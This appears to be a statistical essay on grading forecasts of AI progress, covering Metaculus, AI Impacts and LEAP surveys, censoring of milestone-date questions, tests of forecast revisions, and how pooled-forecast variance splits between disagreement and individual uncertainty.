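| Bell curve (normal) | 0.35% |
| Logistic | 1.2% |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 2.7% |
| Cauchy | 7.8% |

The same answers therefore make the outcome a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-13 event, depending on which curve the analyst fits. The expert never chose between these curves, so a test that rejected the expert's tail would be rejecting the analyst's choice of curve. A threshold-weighted CRPS calculated from such a curve would have the same problem. The "pooled distributions" that Murphy and colleagues build from LEAP answers also rest on assumptions of this kind. These assumptions are reasonable for showing the middle of the experts' views, but they can't establish how likely the experts considered an extreme outcome.

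Quartiles limit what we can learn from some of LEAP's clearest misses. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, which the Forecasting Research Institute took as a sign that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. But we can't tell from the quartiles whether an expert gave a score that high a 20% chance or a 0.2% chance. The score is also a coarse measure, because the set contained only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the Institute's post. A score of 33% therefore means five problems solved, and 14% means about two.

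Surveys can avoid the problem by asking about the tails directly. The 2022 tournament asked for 5th and 95th percentiles as well as medians for the arrival of advanced AI. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120, and the domain experts' from 2029 to 2100. LEAP has occasionally asked about the tails too. One question asked in what year at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all gave a 5% chance of this by the end of 2027. That forecast can be scored without assuming a curve, but it will add only one outcome to the 150 or so needed to test 5% tails.

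## Forecasts of dates, where most questions are still open

We can check a forecast of a benchmark score for the end of 2026 at that date, whether the score is high or low. But a question of the form "when will AI do X?" resolves only if AI does X. Until then, we know only that the date is still in the future, and statisticians call such an observation censored. Most forecasts of AGI and other large milestones are censored, and anyone who scores only the resolved ones will tend to find that milestones came earlier than forecast, even if every forecast was calibrated.

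### Why the first events look early

Suppose someone forecasts the dates of ten unrelated AI milestones. Each forecast has a median of ten years and gives the event the same chance in every year that it hasn't yet happened, which works out at 6.7% a year. The cumulative probability after t years is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

After two years F is 12.9% for each milestone, so about 1.3 of the ten should have happened. An event's PIT is the value of F on the day it happens, so every milestone reached by then has a PIT below 0.13. An analyst who collects only the resolved questions will probably find one or two, which will have taken about a year on average, compared with a median forecast of ten years. The forecasts are calibrated by construction, but the forecaster will seem to have badly underestimated AI because the milestones that would fill the rest of the histogram are still open.

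This bias fades slowly. After ten years, about half of the milestones have happened, all with PITs below 0.5, and after twenty years a quarter are still open.

Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have a milder version of the problem. "Will AI do X by 2030?" can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline, but "no" only when the deadline passes. If an analyst scores a set of such questions in 2027, nearly all of those already resolved will have resolved "yes".

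### Two ways to include the open questions

The simpler remedy is to compare the number of events so far with the number that the forecasts implied:

expected events = Σ Fᵢ(now)

The expected number of events so far is Σ Fᵢ, where Fᵢ is the forecast probability that event i would have happened by now. The sum includes both open and resolved questions. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the count is √(Σ Fᵢ(1 − Fᵢ)). In the example, the expected count is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 1.1. A calibrated forecaster would see no events 25% of the time and four or more 3% of the time.

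The count removes the bias, but it is a weak test in the early years. Even if the milestones arrive twice as fast as forecast, with a median of five years, the chance of four or more events within two years is only 21%. An analyst who rejects calibration only when four or more occur would usually miss the error.

The other remedy keeps the PITs. The PIT of an open question is unknown, but it must be greater than F(now). Medical researchers have the same kind of data when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and since 1958 they have used the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate survival from it. Applied to PITs, the method takes the events in order and reduces the estimate at each one:

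S(u) = Π (1 − 1/nᵢ), over all events with PIT uᵢ ≤ u

Here nᵢ is the number of resolved questions with a PIT of at least uᵢ plus the number of open questions whose F(now) is at least uᵢ. S(u) estimates the share of all PITs above u, which is 1 − u for a calibrated forecaster. If one of the ten milestones has happened, with a PIT of 0.07, the estimate falls to 0.90 at u = 0.07, close to the 0.93 that calibration implies. The estimate stops at u = 0.13 because all nine open questions are censored there. Questions with different ages and medians would extend it to higher values of u.

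*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related test, D-calibration, for predictions of how long individual patients will live. It divides the PIT scale into equal bins and applies a chi-square test. If the analyst ignored the censored patients, the shares in the bins would not add up to one, as *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) explains. So the test spreads each censored case evenly over the part of the scale above its F(now), where a calibrated forecast's PIT is equally likely to be anywhere. With one event at 0.07 and nine open questions, the lowest tenth of the scale holds 1 question, the next tenth 0.7, and each of the others 1.03. A histogram of resolved questions alone would put everything in the lowest tenth.

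Spreading the open questions in this way assumes that the forecasts for them are calibrated. If most questions are open, the histogram will look fairly flat regardless of the forecaster's skill, so a pass is only weak evidence of calibration. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes an alternative, KM-calibration, which compares the average of the predicted curves with a Kaplan-Meier curve of the actual times. For AI milestones, this amounts to repeating the count of events at every point since the forecasts were made, instead of only today.

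The Kaplan-Meier method and D-calibration also assume that whatever censors a case is unrelated to when the event would happen. Haider and colleagues describe this as the usual convention for patients. The assumption can fail for AI questions that stay open because nobody has checked whether the event happened. In 2021, someone who had written many overdue AI questions on Metaculus told Dillon they planned to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but they had not done so eighteen months later.

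### What Dillon found on Metaculus

Dillon's 2021 study shows how much the correction matters. Of 41 Metaculus questions about the dates of AI events, 7 had resolved. Six of those 7 events came before the community's median date, including 5 that came before its 25th percentile. Taken alone, these figures suggest that AI was progressing much faster than the community expected.

Dillon suspected a selection effect and went back to all 41 questions to check what probability the community had given each event of happening by then. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from the ends of each range.

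| Forecast chance that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Expected events | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25 to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50 to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The number of events, seven, is near the bottom of the range the forecasts implied, so the events no longer look like evidence of fast progress. Three of the five "very early" events came from questions in the first row, where any event so far had to fall below the 25th percentile. For the other 11 questions, the forecasts implied about 7 events and 4 happened. If each probability was at the middle of its range and the questions were independent, the chance of 4 or fewer events was about 3%.

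Even that result depends on how one question is counted. According to comments on the site, one of the open questions in the "at least 75%" row should perhaps have resolved, and counting it as an event raises the 3% to 12%. Dillon concluded only that forecasters were, if anything, somewhat too confident that things would happen.

The study's numeric questions had fixed dates, so censoring wasn't a concern. Only 2 of 16 outcomes fell inside the middle 50% of the community's distribution, where a calibrated forecaster would expect 8. If the questions were independent, the chance of 2 or fewer would be about 0.2%. Eight outcomes showed faster or less safe progress than forecast and eight showed slower or safer progress, so the distributions seem to have been too narrow without a consistent bias. The two outcomes inside the middle half were both counts of research papers, which Dillon thought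 easier to extrapolate than, for example, the number of computers exceeding a certain speed on a particular benchmark.

Dillon also examined 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur by a deadline. Their median horizon was 77 days. The community's probabilities added up to about 17.5 events, but 11 happened. If the questions were independent and the community's probabilities were calibrated, there would be a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer events. Forecasts at the community's lower quartile added up to 13.7 events, which would make the chance of 11 or fewer 25%. Any excess of early "yes" resolutions would have raised the number of events, so it can't explain the shortfall.

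The Brier score did not reveal this error. The community scored 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected of a calibrated forecaster with these probabilities. Some events failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with AI capabilities. On one benchmark, nobody seems to have tried to beat the record. On another question, a system met the technical requirements, but its developers didn't submit the result to a journal, which the criteria also required.

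### From three answers to a curve

The longest series of date forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, with 352 respondents from two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, with 2,778 respondents from six.

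For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A common answer in 2016 was a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. The researchers then fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three points. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match all three points of this answer exactly, and the closest fit gives about 12%, 48% and 92%. The group's forecast is the average of everyone's curves.

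A gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can't directly represent the view that AI may never do the task. In 2023 some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" for one of the dates, and the analysts entered 100 million years instead. They report that the exact number made no difference.

The wording of the question makes a much bigger difference. Half the respondents get three probabilities and supply the years, and the rest get three years and supply the probabilities. The two versions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the first group gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked instead about the automation of all occupations, the 50% date was about 70 years later.

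| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that AI can do all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that AI can do all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

If HLMI arrives in 2040, its PIT will be 0.5 for respondents who got one wording of the question and much lower for those who got the other. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally. A calibration test of the combined curve is therefore partly a test of the equal weighting.

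These forecasts of HLMI are still almost untested. The 2016 respondents gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not, so we know only that the PIT is above 0.1.

### The milestones of 2016

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, some of which were due within a few years. Levermore (2023) scored them in February 2023, using the median answers of respondents who gave years. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a leading lab could achieve it within a year of trying. To allow for that year, Levermore compared forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with public results after 6.5 years.

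| Forecast chance after 5.5 years | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10 to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50 to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Ten milestones had been reached, close to the total of about nine that Levermore estimates the researchers' forecasts implied. Six of the ten arrived before their median dates, including transcribing speech as well as a person and writing simple Python programs. Looking only at these ten could make the researchers seem too cautious, because it leaves out the milestones that had not been reached.

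If the milestones were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be about 2.2, so any count from 5 to 14 would have been unsurprising. Levermore's judgments of which milestones had been reached were partly subjective, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the total. A total of 7 would be compatible with the forecasts, but 15 would be two and a half standard deviations above the expected count. Whether the outcomes fit the forecasts therefore depends on how strictly someone reads descriptions such as "write an essay for a high-school history class that would receive high grades", which Levermore judged AI not to have met.

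People can disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone, even one that sounds clear. AI Impacts' *Atari early* treated superhuman play on all Atari games, which researchers had expected around 2026, as already achieved, though it cautioned against reading much into the first few results. Levermore didn't count the milestone as reached.

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the researchers. Multiplying all their dates by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, which supports their general sense of pace. Shuffling the dates among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests that the researchers also had some idea which tasks would come first. But someone who gave every milestone a probability of 31%, the share that AI reached, would have scored 0.215, almost as well. This is a hard standard, because nobody knew that share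 in 2016. Levermore's method also worsens the researchers' score by rounding most of their probabilities down to 10%. Using 20% for the second row of the table, about the average of Levermore's own estimates, gives 0.19.

The overall count also combines errors in opposite directions, as the Metaculus tournament's results did. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

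A better test of the survey became possible in 2026. Researchers had given 20 of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Forecasts from respondents who supplied probabilities rather than years could not be tested before then, because the earliest year they were asked about was ten years away. These respondents were often more cautious. The median respondent who supplied years gave AI a 50% chance of producing a Top 40 song within ten years, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave it 27.5%.

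The most striking results since Levermore's count are in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis three years later. If the proof meets the survey's condition of no further human input, and the forecast chance was constant each year, the PIT is about 0.07. The proof doesn't show that AI has reached another milestone, proving theorems worthy of top journals, because that requires AI to routinely come up with such theorems itself and prove them. The even-odds date for that milestone was 2059 in the 2016 survey and 2045 in the 2023 survey.

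A score that counts only resolved forecasts would favor early successes like these, so a fair score must also include milestones that were late. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of the game Angry Birds by about 2020, and to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022. Levermore judged that AI had done neither by February 2023.

### Grading recent forecasts of the pace

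In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most people had expected it to be slower. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026 were also too low. Because the groups were all forecasting the same 18 months, their shared error is closer to one observation than to several independent ones.

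AI progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who work at the project, estimated in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the scenario's team, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast" case. If that was right, there was an 80% chance that progress would be slower than the scenario, so the slower pace doesn't make it a bad forecast.

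A more recent forecast from the group missed more clearly. In August its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read this as a factor of 1.7, which puts the PIT above 0.96. The outcome is uncertain, however, because METR would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

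### Revisions as a test before the outcome

Forecasters who revise their forecasts can be tested before the event happens. Let pₜ be the probability that someone gives today to AGI by 2040. If they use their information well, it equals the average of the probabilities they might give at the next update:

pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁ | what they know now]

A forecaster who expects to give an event a 60% probability next year should already give it 60%. Revisions should therefore average zero, and earlier revisions shouldn't help predict later ones. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this test of forecasts in 1987. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecaster is probably responding to news too slowly.

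Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derived a second test, based on the size of the revisions. If a rational forecaster starts at probability p and eventually learns the answer, the squared revisions add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, that average is 0.16. Four moves between 20% and 40% already add up to 0.16, but they leave the forecaster back at 20%, no closer to an answer. One such path is weak evidence, but a forecaster who does this on many questions is overreacting to news.

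Both tests work for the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not directly for median dates, which is how most people report AGI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone the same chance of happening each year, with a median of ten years. If a year passes without the event, the median is still ten years away, so the forecast date becomes a year later. There is a 50% chance that the event won't happen in the first ten years, in which case the forecaster will move the date later ten times in a row. These revisions are still rational, because the small delays balance the chance that the event happens soon.

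### The surveys and the forecasting panel

The AI Impacts surveys show this effect. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved from 2025 to 2029. Assuming a constant yearly chance between the dates they gave, it would have moved that far if they had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived in those six years, so the shift need not reflect growing pessimism. On the same assumption, their 50% date would have moved from 2061 to about 2065. The 2022 survey put it at 2060, so researchers were slightly more optimistic than the passage of time alone would imply.

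The next revision was larger. In one year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the even-odds date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The change in probability was less dramatic. On the same assumption, the chance of HLMI by 2047 rose from 36% in the 2022 survey to 50% in the 2023 survey. The square of that 14-point change is 0.02, less than a tenth of the 0.23 that a rational forecaster starting at 36% should expect squared changes to total by 2047. The revision is fairly large for one year out of 25, but not large enough to suggest overreaction.

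Forecasts for near-term milestones changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts the second time and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. A sudden general improvement in AI might have moved nearly all of them earlier, so it's a little odd that the HLMI forecast moved so much further. This may be because researchers have much weaker views about distant dates and so change those forecasts more easily.

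The surveys also had different respondents each time, although Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences had views very similar to the rest. A proper test of revisions needs the same people to answer again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that some of the 2016 respondents did so in 2019. Their even-odds date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The change was also in the opposite direction to the shift after ChatGPT, so the surveys don't show researchers steadily moving their dates earlier.

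LEAP is a cleaner example because its panelists revised a forecast for a fixed date. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Revisions to an expected level should be unpredictable, just like revisions to a probability. But the same nine months of news moved both groups, so their changes count as a single revision, regardless of how many people took part. Among individual participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

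### Revisions to AGI dates

Public AGI forecasts have changed direction several times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* collects dates from people and groups who have made more than one prediction. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the Metaculus community moved its date later, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Everyone in the collection who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. The 2025 shift suggests that the Metaculus community was not simply slow to accept that AI is advancing quickly, because its dates should then have kept moving earlier that year.

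The AI Futures Project has documented its revisions in more detail. The table tracks the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose predicted dates are usually the earliest in the group. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. A Superhuman AI Researcher could also replace the best human researchers.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
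|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the change to mid-2028 and a similar-sized change in Eli Lifland's forecast. Lifland's dates have also moved both earlier and later. His median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025.

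Kokotajlo moved his forecast later twice and then earlier three times. Repeated moves in the same direction may mean that a forecaster is taking in news too slowly, but if a coin toss decided the direction of each revision, five revisions would change direction at most once 31% of the time. The correlation between successive revisions has a standard error of about 1/√n for n pairs, so it would take about 45 pairs for a correlation of 0.3 to be two standard errors above zero.

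The milestones in the table also differ, and one definition changed along the way. In August the group decided its forecasts would assume AI companies go as fast as technically possible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that some members had already been assuming this and that the group hadn't previously been clear about it. Leaving out possible slowdowns makes forecast dates earlier even without any news about AI.

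A run of revisions in one direction may also result from which questions an analyst checks. If AI reaches one of these milestones in 2027, every forecaster who gave it a 20% chance must have gone from 20% to 100% by then, mostly by moving upward. They will seem to have updated too slowly even if each revision was unpredictable when they made it. Revisions should average out only over all questions, including those where the event never happened. An analyst who checks only the milestones that AI has reached therefore repeats the mistake of scoring only resolved questions.

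Agreement among forecasters adds little evidence, because they read the same news. METR's estimate was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's November update, after which all its authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people reconsidering their dates in response to the same report. It also describes many skeptics. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, most of those revisions will have been wrong for the same reason.

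How accurate forecasters were over one year hasn't helped much in choosing between early and late dates. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast for HLMI was 2030, 17 years earlier than in the 2023 survey of researchers. The AI Futures Project found that AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the survey's short-term questions as those who expected it later.

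The dates will become testable at very different times. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, so its absence then would be a clear miss. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Both forecasts now assume no deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies slow AI development, the questions will go unresolved. A slowdown is probably most likely when powerful AI seems close, so it would disproportionately cut short forecasts of events that were about to happen. That would violate the Kaplan-Meier method's assumption that when a forecast is cut short is unrelated to when the event would have happened.

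## Disagreement between forecasters and uncertainty within each of them

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work on the same project and read the same news, but the dates by which they are 90% sure an Automated Coder will exist are forty years apart. A gap like this can arise because one forecaster is less sure than the other, or because they disagree about when the event is most likely. Similarly, a wide range of forecasts from a larger group can come from people who are all very unsure, or from people who are each quite sure of a different answer, in which case most of them must be overconfident.

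### Splitting the variance of a pooled forecast

A linear pool is the average of several people's probability distributions. If one forecaster gives a benchmark score above 80% a 10% chance and another gives it a 30% chance, the pool gives it 20%. Suppose that forecaster i's distribution has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and that the average of the n means is m̄. By the law of total variance,

pool variance = (1/n) Σ vᵢ + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

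The first term is the average uncertainty within forecasters, and the second is the disagreement between them. The two add up because, if we pick a forecaster i at random and draw an outcome from that person's distribution, the expected squared distance between the outcome and m̄ is vᵢ + (mᵢ − m̄)². Averaging this over the forecasters gives the formula.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the split with two imaginary forecasters of US GDP growth in 2030. Each gives a probability of rapid AI progress and two distributions for growth, one if progress is rapid and one if it is slow or moderate.

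| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth if progress is rapid (mean, standard deviation) | 8.0%, 0.9 | 6.0%, 0.9 |
| Growth otherwise (mean, standard deviation) | 2.0%, 0.6 | 2.4%, 0.6 |
| Overall mean | 4.4% | 2.76% |
| Overall variance | 9.18 | 1.57 |

A's overall mean is 0.4 × 8.0 + 0.6 × 2.0, or 4.4. Uncertainty inside the two scenarios contributes 0.54 to A's variance, and not knowing which scenario will happen contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × (8.0 − 2.0)², or 8.64. The average variance of the two forecasters is 5.38. Their means are each 0.82 from the midpoint of 3.58, so disagreement adds 0.82², or 0.67, to the average variance. This gives the pool a variance of 6.05, of which disagreement accounts for 11%.

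That share is no higher because A is so unsure which scenario will happen that B's view falls well inside A's own range, even though A considers rapid progress four times as likely as B does.

Karger and colleagues also divide the variance by scenario, and calculate that differences between forecasters account for about 14% of it. This figure is higher because they compare forecasters within each scenario, giving more weight to those who think the scenario is likely. Both calculations are correct, but shares from studies that use different calculations aren't strictly comparable.

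The imaginary example is based on a real survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, in which about 120 economists and AI experts forecast growth and other economic outcomes. The difference between the scenarios accounts for only about 5% of the variance of their pooled growth forecast in both 2030 and 2050, compared with 89% in the example, so learning how fast AI had progressed by 2030 would hardly narrow the forecast. Disagreement accounts for 16% of the variance for 2030 and 27% for 2050, and almost all of it concerns how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. These shares leave out 7% of the economists' forecasts for 2030 and 22% of the AI experts', presumably because their answers for the scenarios were inconsistent with their overall forecasts.

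### Disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty

Most economic surveys collect only a single number from each respondent. Economists have therefore often used the spread of those numbers to measure how uncertain the future is. Whether this works depends on why forecasts go wrong. If y is the outcome, then

(1/n) Σ (y − mᵢ)² = (y − m̄)² + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The average squared error of individual forecasters equals the squared error of their average forecast plus their disagreement. Disagreement measures how much their errors differ and contains no information about the error they share.

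*Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) models each forecaster's error as the sum of a small bias, a shock common to everyone and an individual error. Suppose the common shock to a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 9 points and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 3. A typical forecaster's error is then √(81 + 9), or about 9.5 points, but the forecasts differ from one another by only about 3. If the common shock's standard deviation doubles, the typical error rises to about 18 points and the disagreement stays at 3.

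Disagreement between forecasters works as a proxy for uncertainty if the common shock stays the same size, because changes in total uncertainty then come from individual errors. It also works if turbulence increases both the common shock and disagreement. It fails when all the forecasters rely on the same mistaken assumption.

Economists have tested disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty on surveys that collect whole distributions, with mixed results. *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) reviews the evidence. In 1987 Zarnowitz and Lambros found a modest positive association between the two in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Giordani and Söderlind found a stronger one in 2003 with a longer sample. Critics objected that they had fitted bell curves to the answers of people who put all their probability in one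 or two ranges, which is too little information to determine a curve. Lahiri and Sheng reported in 2010 that disagreement and uncertainty moved together meaningfully only when volatility was low, as the model of common shocks would predict if those shocks keep a steady size in calm periods.

The choice of years can also change the answer. In 2008, Boero and colleagues found little support for the proxy in a Bank of England survey. When they later added data from the financial crisis, they found a strong positive correlation between disagreement and uncertainty, possibly because the crisis raised both at once. Rich and Tracy still consider the proxy unreliable, since its users can't know whether the next few years will include a crisis.

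Rich and Tracy's own study looked at individuals instead of group averages. It covered forecasts of euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment one year ahead, made between 1999 and 2014 by about 50 respondents per survey. They measured each person's uncertainty by the distance between the quartiles of their distribution, and disagreement by the average distance between their forecast and everyone else's. People who disagreed more with the others were slightly more uncertain, but disagreement explained little of the variation in uncertainty, and the relationship did not hold up after adjusting for differences between people and dates. When Rich and Tracy compared whole distributions instead of single numbers, disagreement explained a little over 8% of the variation in uncertainty, and less after the same adjustments.

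Uncertainty depended largely on the forecaster, and people who gave wide distributions in one quarter tended to do so in the next. Disagreement depended much more on the date, and it jumped during the financial crisis. Rich and Tracy did find disagreement useful in one way, because in any given survey, people whose forecasts were far from the others' tended to be less accurate, and they later revised their forecasts by more.

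The result can even depend on the measure of spread. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2025) examined the inflation forecasts of 21,469 American consumers from 2013 to 2024. The correlation from month to month between average uncertainty and disagreement was 0.31 when both were measured by variance. It was 0.04 with a measure that is based on a score related to the CRPS and gives less weight to extreme answers.

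### When AI forecasters agree

AI forecasters have several times made the same mistake as one another. In the AI Digest survey, respondents saw an outdated figure for AI company revenue. LEAP panelists forecasting the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI saw a starting value of 2%, but a later version of the underlying study gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Starting from the same low number can make everyone's forecasts too low without increasing the spread between them.

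In LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the medians of the experts, the superforecasters and the public were within half an hour of each other, and all three look far too low. Individuals within each group may still have disagreed, but anyone who took the closeness of the medians as a sign of accuracy would probably have been misled.

Agreement is even less informative when the forecasters are copies of one AI model. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) gave a language model many personas and asked each for macroeconomic forecasts. The middle half of the personas' forecasts usually spanned less than 0.001 percentage points, about a hundredth of the spread among human forecasters. Yet the personas' average error was often similar to the humans', and identical in seven of sixteen comparisons. If the spread of the personas' forecasts had measured their uncertainty, the forecasts should have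 been almost perfectly accurate.

A correlation between disagreement and error can also arise because some things are harder to forecast. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examined asset-price forecasts that a council of AI advisors issued between April and July 2026. The council made smaller errors when its members agreed, but a forecast that prices wouldn't change showed much of the same pattern. The advisors agreed about stable assets, which almost any method forecasts well. An asset's past volatility was a better guide than the advisors' disagreement to which forecasts would have small errors.

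### The split on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP collects both kinds of spread. Its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and in the first three surveys the median expert spent 44 minutes on each. Panelists can win prizes for accuracy, and Murphy and colleagues grade each of their quartiles with a proper score. If q is the stated percentile for probability τ and y is the outcome, the penalty is

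τ (y − q) if y is above q
(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

If an expert gives q as the 75th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 when the outcome is one unit above q and 0.25 when it is one unit below. An expert who wants the best expected score therefore sets q so that the outcome is three times as likely to fall below it as above it.

Three percentiles don't determine a variance, so Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's answers. They use a beta distribution for quantities with limits at both ends, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit at only one end. Then they average the distributions into a linear pool and split its variance. Across all questions of this type in the first three surveys, 49% of the variance was uncertainty within forecasters and 51% was disagreement between them.

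In the forecasts of work hours, experts were less sure about later years, and the differences between them grew even faster than their own uncertainty. The pool's standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, while the within-forecaster share of its variance fell from 65% to 53%. These figures imply that the typical expert's own standard deviation grew from about 4.6 to 16 points, and the standard deviation of the experts' means from about 3.4 to 15.

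Other forecasts don't all follow this pattern. The table shows some from LEAP and some from the survey by Karger and colleagues.

| Forecast | Year | Within forecasters | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI (LEAP) | 2025 | 65% | 35% |
| | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Self-driving share of ride-hailing trips (LEAP) | 2027 | 53% | 47% |
| | 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| AI-discovered share of new drug sales (LEAP) | 2027 | 41% | 59% |
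| | 2040 | 48% | 52% |
| GDP growth (Karger and colleagues) | 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| | 2050 | 73% | 27% |
| Labor force participation (Karger and colleagues) | 2030 | 86% | 14% |
| | 2050 | 48% | 52% |

Experts disagree much less about economic growth and labor force participation in 2030 than about AI's effects on drugs or transport, probably because decades of economic data give them a common starting point. For 2050, that starting point matters less, and experts disagree about labor force participation as much as they do about many AI questions.

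Some disagreement between forecasters comes from how they interpreted a question or when they answered it, rather than from different opinions about AI. LEAP excluded a question on the use of AI in schools because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways. If the question had been kept, this confusion would have looked like a difference of opinion. In the AI Digest survey, some of the spread in FrontierMath forecasts arose because some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model and others answered after.

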